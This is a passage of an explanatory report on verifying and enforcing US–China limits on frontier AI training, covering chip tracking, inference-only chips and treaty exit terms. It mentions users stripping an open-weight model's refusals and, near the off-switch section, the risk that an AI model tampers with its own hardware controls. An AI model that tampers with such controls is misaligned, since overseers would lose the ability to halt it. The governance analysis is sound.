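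Limits on AI could affect many ordinary businesses, whereas none suffered when the superpowers stopped building missile silos. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that sells automated business management, told Bloomberg that it had cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, according to El Financiero. Its founder said he would use Anthropic's models if cost were no problem.

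In the repeated game, giving up such benefits lowers *R*, the value of restraint. If *R* falls from 3 to 2 in the example with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, the tolerable lag drops from ten periods to three. A limit that stopped only the largest training runs and left existing models in use would lose much less of this value than a general freeze, so it would also be easier to keep.

Trade gives the United States and China leverage over each other that the Cold War superpowers lacked. The United States and the Soviet Union bought little from each other, whereas Chinese developers want American chips, and American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models. Either government could respond to a violation of an agreement by cutting off something the other country uses. The leverage is unequal, however. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a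 disruption in chip supply as the United States.

Negotiators on AI would face much faster change than nuclear negotiators did. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, long enough for the United States to begin deploying missiles with several warheads. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued through talks as long as those on SALT I, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about tenfold before a treaty was signed. A fixed numerical limit could be out of date by the time it took effect, and discovering a violation even a few months late could matter more than it did for missiles.

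The nuclear superpowers did not release working bombs to the public, but many AI developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy and run the models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

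Developers of open-weight models lose control over how people use them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on software. A user who runs the model privately can remove even those refusals. Chips still limit how many copies someone can run, as uranium limits how many bombs a country can build, but the difficult work of making the model is already done.

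Inspectors could not recall a model once thousands of people had downloaded it. A cap on training would therefore leave every published model in circulation, and a country that secretly broke the cap could make its new model permanently available by releasing the weights. The United States and China would need to agree on what their companies may publish as well as what they may train, before either country released a model that both considered too dangerous.

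## Whether limits on AI development could be verified and kept

A cap on training is useful only if each government can catch the other breaking it before the prohibited model is finished, because afterwards the developer can copy the model to other computers or publish it. Inspectors under the INF Treaty looked for missiles of a known size leaving a factory gate, whereas AI inspectors would have to find out what thousands of identical chips were calculating.

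### What a rival can observe

Chip production is the easiest thing to monitor because so few companies can do it. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes every machine that prints the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex. The economist Barry Eichengreen and two Berkeley colleagues point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that delivering one of ASML's machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

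Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. Legal sales produce invoices, customs forms and tax claims, but smuggling produces few of these records. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it.

Large data centres are difficult to hide because satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites could not pick out a cluster of sixteen H100s, which would use about 22 kilowatts.

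A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) therefore concludes that unilateral monitoring can reveal the broad scale of a country's AI activity but is of limited use for checking rules about which computations it may run.

Staff are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the 2025 treaty against superintelligence, estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. An intelligence agency might notice if many of them stopped publishing at once. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission.

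### Checking a compute limit step by step

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks for inspectors: checking that declared uses of AI chips obey the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

| Step | Type of monitoring | Secrets at risk | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the chips | Cooperative | A country's total computing power, including its armed forces' share | Available, but old sales records have gaps |
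| Locate them | Mostly cooperative, with help from satellites and power data | Where military and intelligence agencies do their computing | Site visits are possible now; chips that report their own location need better security |
| Confirm what they run | Cooperative | Models, code, data and military uses | Mostly proposals |
| Search for undeclared sites | Mostly unilateral, with some inspections | Anything at a site that inspectors ask to enter | Available, but nobody knows how small a site they would find |

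In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues also count chips as one cluster if connections faster than 25 gigabits a second join them, so an owner could not escape the limit of 16 H100s by dividing a large cluster between buildings. Governments could check the declarations only as well as the available records allowed, and two published estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differed by 50 per cent. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other has not declared all its chips.

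They would locate the chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Engineers have also proposed chips that report roughly where they are. The chip answers signals from servers at known places, and the delay shows how far away it could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from the server. That is too imprecise to help a rival much in choosing targets. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. In May 2025 members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to require location checks on export-controlled chips, according to Fudan University. An owner could still refuse to update a chip's software, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors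 to have physical access at first.

Confirming what the chips run is the hardest step. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six largely independent layers of checking:

1. security features inside each chip record traces of its work;
2. taps on the cables between chips compare the traffic with the declared work;
3. sensors measure power use and other physical signs, while a trusted computer repeats parts of the declared work to see whether the totals add up;
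4. whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations;
5. inspectors interview staff;
6. intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

The security features inside the chips could give the most complete view, but China would have to trust those in American-designed chips. Governments could fit some taps and sensors to chips already in use. The last three layers could begin fairly soon because they need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers substantially improve them.

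The accounting would also have to be very precise. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours a month. Reaching the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or less than 4 per cent of that. Inspectors who could account for 95 per cent of the site's work would still leave enough unexplained for one prohibited run every month.

The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for verification that meets at least one of three standards. Inspectors could account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, erase the chips' memory every few minutes so that a secret training run kept losing its progress, or recompute enough of the chips' outputs to leave almost no room for hidden data. Its author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards.

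Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work. Their scheme needs new monitoring devices in data centres and a "mutually verified" data centre, whose hardware and software both sides have checked. That centre could run tests on confidential records without revealing them to the other side. The five-year forecast depends on engineering that nobody has done yet, so it deserves less confidence than the judgement about today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms from deployable to speculative, and also finds that they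 need more research before they can support verifiable international agreements.

For the last step, each government would rely mainly on its own intelligence agencies and could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Under the draft, the US–Chinese Executive Council approves these inspections and acts only by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues take as their model for challenge inspections, makes blocking much harder because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it.

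### How many hidden chips would matter

The answer depends on how low the limit is. The table below compares the draft treaty's limit with a training run the size of the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The statistician William Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI's run used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The last column assumes that the run used 100,000 chips for five months and that the hidden chips are as fast as OpenAI's. H100s would take longer.

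| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time for an Astra-sized run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | More than 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 42 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 5 months |

A government could tolerate a rival hiding a few thousand chips if the limit on training were close to the present frontier. Under the draft treaty's limit, a thousand hidden chips would be enough to break the limit in less than two weeks. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, but a low limit is much harder to verify.

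Fithian compares secretly training a frontier model to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection instead of just the *Mona Lisa*. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. The comparison is fair for a single site but less reassuring about the total stock of chips, because the gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of chips smuggled into China is 13 times the number in the last row of the table. Most of the smuggled chips are presumably used for ordinary commercial work, but American inspectors could not use sales records to tell whether China had declared them all.

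### What a limit on training leaves open

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third every year. A fixed limit therefore gets weaker even if everybody obeys it. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, a level of training that the draft now leaves unrestricted. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and to less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed about sevenfold on its own.

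The draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either Washington or Beijing could refuse to approve it, perhaps because its companies had already planned their work around the old thresholds.

Governments could slow the erosion by restricting research on algorithms, as the draft does, but research is much harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would check everything people ask AI models, and every answer, for prohibited work. That would expose a great deal of private, commercial and military information. It would also miss research done on chips that inspectors did not know about, and this kind of research may need relatively few chips. A country could develop a better method at a small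 secret site and then use it at a large monitored one. Scher and colleagues would guard against this by allowing medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods, so that an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

A developer can also make a model more capable without more training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), models trained below 10²⁵ operations can reach frontier-level performance if they use more computing power on each answer, for example by trying many solutions or reasoning for longer. Running a trained model, called inference, is also what ordinary customers pay for, and it uses the same chips as training. A limit that covered only training would miss an increasingly important source of progress, but limiting inference as well would mean monitoring the everyday use of AI.

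A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors could watch a government delete a copy, but they could not prove that it was the last one. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard they would be to reverse. It rates the public release of autonomous models "almost impossible" to reverse, its worst category.

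### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, two of its authors, described the plan to Nautilus. It would work roughly like this:

1. The United States and China agree to stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
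2. Factories switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of little practical use for training.
3. Until there are enough of the new chips, inspectors register the old ones and check that they are not training.
4. Owners gradually retire the old chips.

A chip can run a model without being able to train it because running a model leaves its parameters unchanged. Training requires calculating how each parameter contributed to an error, adjusting billions of them and sharing the changes among thousands of chips. A designer can leave out or restrict the operations that training needs. In the most extreme design, the circuit contains one approved model's parameters, so nobody can change them. Mint reports that such chips already exist but sell poorly because new models replace old ones so quickly, a problem that a pause would remove. But if someone discovered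 a dangerous flaw in the approved model, the owner might have to replace the chip.

The main attraction is that inspectors could concentrate on a few factories. Once the old chips were gone, inspectors would no longer have to tell training from ordinary use at every data centre. People could keep using current AI systems and businesses could expand them, so each country would give up less by complying. Eichengreen and his colleagues also propose keeping some training-capable chips at internationally governed sites for open scientific work.

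Inference-only chips may be less restricted than the plan requires, and a government that wanted to cheat would put far more work into converting them for training than a hobbyist would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, but warns that users could probably convert some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort.

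The first few years would also be the most dangerous, because the old chips would still work and the tools to check them are unfinished. The plan depends on a nearly complete register of those chips, so hidden hardware would still be a problem.

Better algorithms are a greater threat to the later years of a pause. If training kept becoming three times as efficient each year, repeating an Astra-sized run would take about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers need chips to test ideas at scale. But the inference-only chips could still run existing models that are good at research, and those models might find better training methods for use on hidden chips or after the pause ended. Eichengreen and his colleagues accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast training efficiency improves. They also worry that the United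 States or China might lose patience, and that companies with approved models could become monopolists.

### Daley's three warnings

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology would settle these problems. Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every large training run in advance but could still carry it out, giving each some warning of what the other was about to build. Daley warns of three dangers, drawn from the history of arms control, and argues that each makes the others worse.

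The evidence that shows compliance can also reveal secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might study how a data centre connects its chips and how heavily it uses them. That could reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its most valuable work. To address this, Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre that would release only the result of a check. Daley calls for a similar safeguard, "filterability", which would let the inspected country confirm what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. He adds that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state.

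AI also helps inspectors infer more secrets from the information they receive. Even a series of reports stating only that a company is complying could reveal the timing of its experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, hiring records and electricity data. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with more powerful systems. Governments could agree to limit how long anyone keeps the data and could test how much the reports reveal, but these measures would not restrict what spies learn by other means.

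Daley's last warning, taken from Nancy Gallagher's history of the nuclear test-ban debates, is that technical evidence alone cannot settle how much verification is enough. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a full test ban assumed this would be easy and said any remaining doubt ruled out a treaty, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do unnoticed. Politicians could have the same argument about every imaginable way of hiding a training run. Daley recommends joint testing before each side settles on a position. An international group of seismologists spent two decades on methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty later adopted, but AI experts would have to work in much shorter cycles.

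These problems form a loop. Fear of spying leads a country to allow less access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley thinks his remedies can slow this loop but not stop it. Judging by the INF Treaty, leaders can sometimes stop it, but inspectors at a data centre might see much more than those at a missile plant did.

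Some people think existing tools are good enough for a slowdown. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors audit the jobs that use the most computing power, to check whether AI systems are designing their successors. They could also limit how long AI agents work on their own. In a forum discussion of the article, *an international ai slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, one participant objects that inspectors would never see classified sites. Another replies that governments could make sure those sites have too few chips to matter, or punish a refusal to admit inspectors. The first option depends on outsiders being able to count the chips at a site without entering it.

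### Responding to a violation

A government that discovers a violation needs a response that the violator fears. The draft treaty again relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or suspended access to each other's markets.

If either the United States or China broke an agreement, the other's most obvious punishment would be to resume the race, and in the repeated game the threat of this punishment sustains cooperation. But a government that signed because it thought a race might kill everyone would endanger itself by resuming one, and its rival would know that, which makes the threat less credible. Smaller penalties would hurt the rival less but be more credible.

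Chips could also be designed to help enforce an agreement. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with thousands of small security blocks throughout, which stop the chip from working unless it keeps receiving fresh authorisation. Future versions could require approval from several countries, so that one country could halt another's violation by withholding approval instead of attacking. But such chips would take years to design, and replacing existing chips would take longer. Washington also seems very unlikely to let Beijing switch off chips that American hospitals or armed forces rely on. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and favours chips that can slow AI work when necessary. It adds that most proposals guard against unauthorised people but overlook the risk that the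 AI model itself might tamper with the controls.

Any response has to take effect before the violator gains a decisive lead. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. The forum post *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause* proposes designing an AI agreement around the same measure. The time available would depend on what the agreement left in place:

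| What remains | What a violator still has to do | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Working data centres with training-capable chips | Train the model | 4 to 6 months for an Astra-sized run |
| Training-capable chips without a large data centre | Build the data centre, then train | 8 to 18 months |
| Inference-only chips and the factories that make them | Make and install new training chips, then train | Probably more than a year |
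| No AI chips and no factories for them | Rebuild the whole industry | A decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues |

The second row uses construction times from Finke: four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. The third row is only a guess, because nobody has tried it. All the times would get shorter as algorithms improved.

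The time inspectors have to catch a violation can shrink because factories keep making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a US–Chinese agreement in 2029 and a five-year pause from 2035. If a country's computing power doubled every year of the pause, it would be 32 times greater at the end. A training run that took five months at the start would then take about five days. Inspectors who needed a month to recognise a violation would be fast enough in the first year but far too slow by the fifth. Limiting new production to inference-only chips would avoid much of this problem, because the new chips would add little to anyone's ability to train models.

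### Countries outside the agreement

The draft treaty's export controls could work well against outsiders at first, since most of the necessary companies are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany and the United States. China would not accept Taiwan as a party, so the draft suggests copying an existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international nuclear inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

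Countries outside the agreement would matter more over time. A country with a few thousand chips cannot reach today's frontier, but it might after several years of improvements in algorithms, and the members would then have to decide whether to stop it by force. China or the United States could also evade the limit by using data centres in a friendly non-member country. Daley therefore thinks even a two-party agreement would depend on help from every country that hosts relevant chips or cloud services.

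### How members could leave

Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to train at the permitted limit and is building a data centre for them. The members want to be free to respond before it catches up, so the notice period for withdrawal should be no longer than the construction would take. Finke recommends four months, which is the record construction time. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require longer notice, with four months at the 28th percentile.

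This four-month notice period suits a race against an outsider better than one between members. A member that already had working data centres could prepare its code and data during those months and start training the day its withdrawal took effect. A longer period would give its rival more warning of a lawful exit, but it would also leave both more exposed to an outsider, and it would not stop a government from cheating.

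An agreement could also end because it had worked. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveys specifies the conditions for ending the whole treaty. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies might spend the last year preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it and resent the loss of control. Finke recommends combining the two, with a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development can safely continue. The members could then raise the training limit in stages.

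Members might still be able to leave the agreement even if it had no exit terms. The Vienna Convention generally bars withdrawal from a treaty without such terms, but sometimes allows it after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

### Which limits governments could check

| Limit | Could governments check it? | What this depends on |
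|---|---|---|
| Production of new AI chips | Now | Access to a small number of factories, including Chinese ones |
| Construction of very large data centres | Now, mostly by satellite | The site's size and power use |
| Frontier-scale training at declared sites | Roughly now, reliably only with new tools | Taps, sensors and trusted computers that engineers have yet to build |
| Required safety tests before release | With new tools | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |
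| Any training above 10²⁴ operations | With new tools, and perhaps only for a few years | A nearly complete register of chips and slower progress in algorithms |
| Speed of self-improvement | No known method | An agreed way to measure it |
| Secret research on algorithms | No known method | Informers, since it needs few people and few chips |
| Deletion of every copy of a model | No known method | Proof that no other copy exists |

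Military uses of AI are also very hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of work would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, because the devices move and armies will not let a rival inspect them.

A freeze on new AI chips is the easiest limit to check, but China has good reason to reject it because it would preserve the American lead in computing power. The inference-only plan might be easier for China to accept, because American companies would eventually have to retire their training chips too. Until then, however, China would have to rely on monitoring tools that do not yet work well enough.
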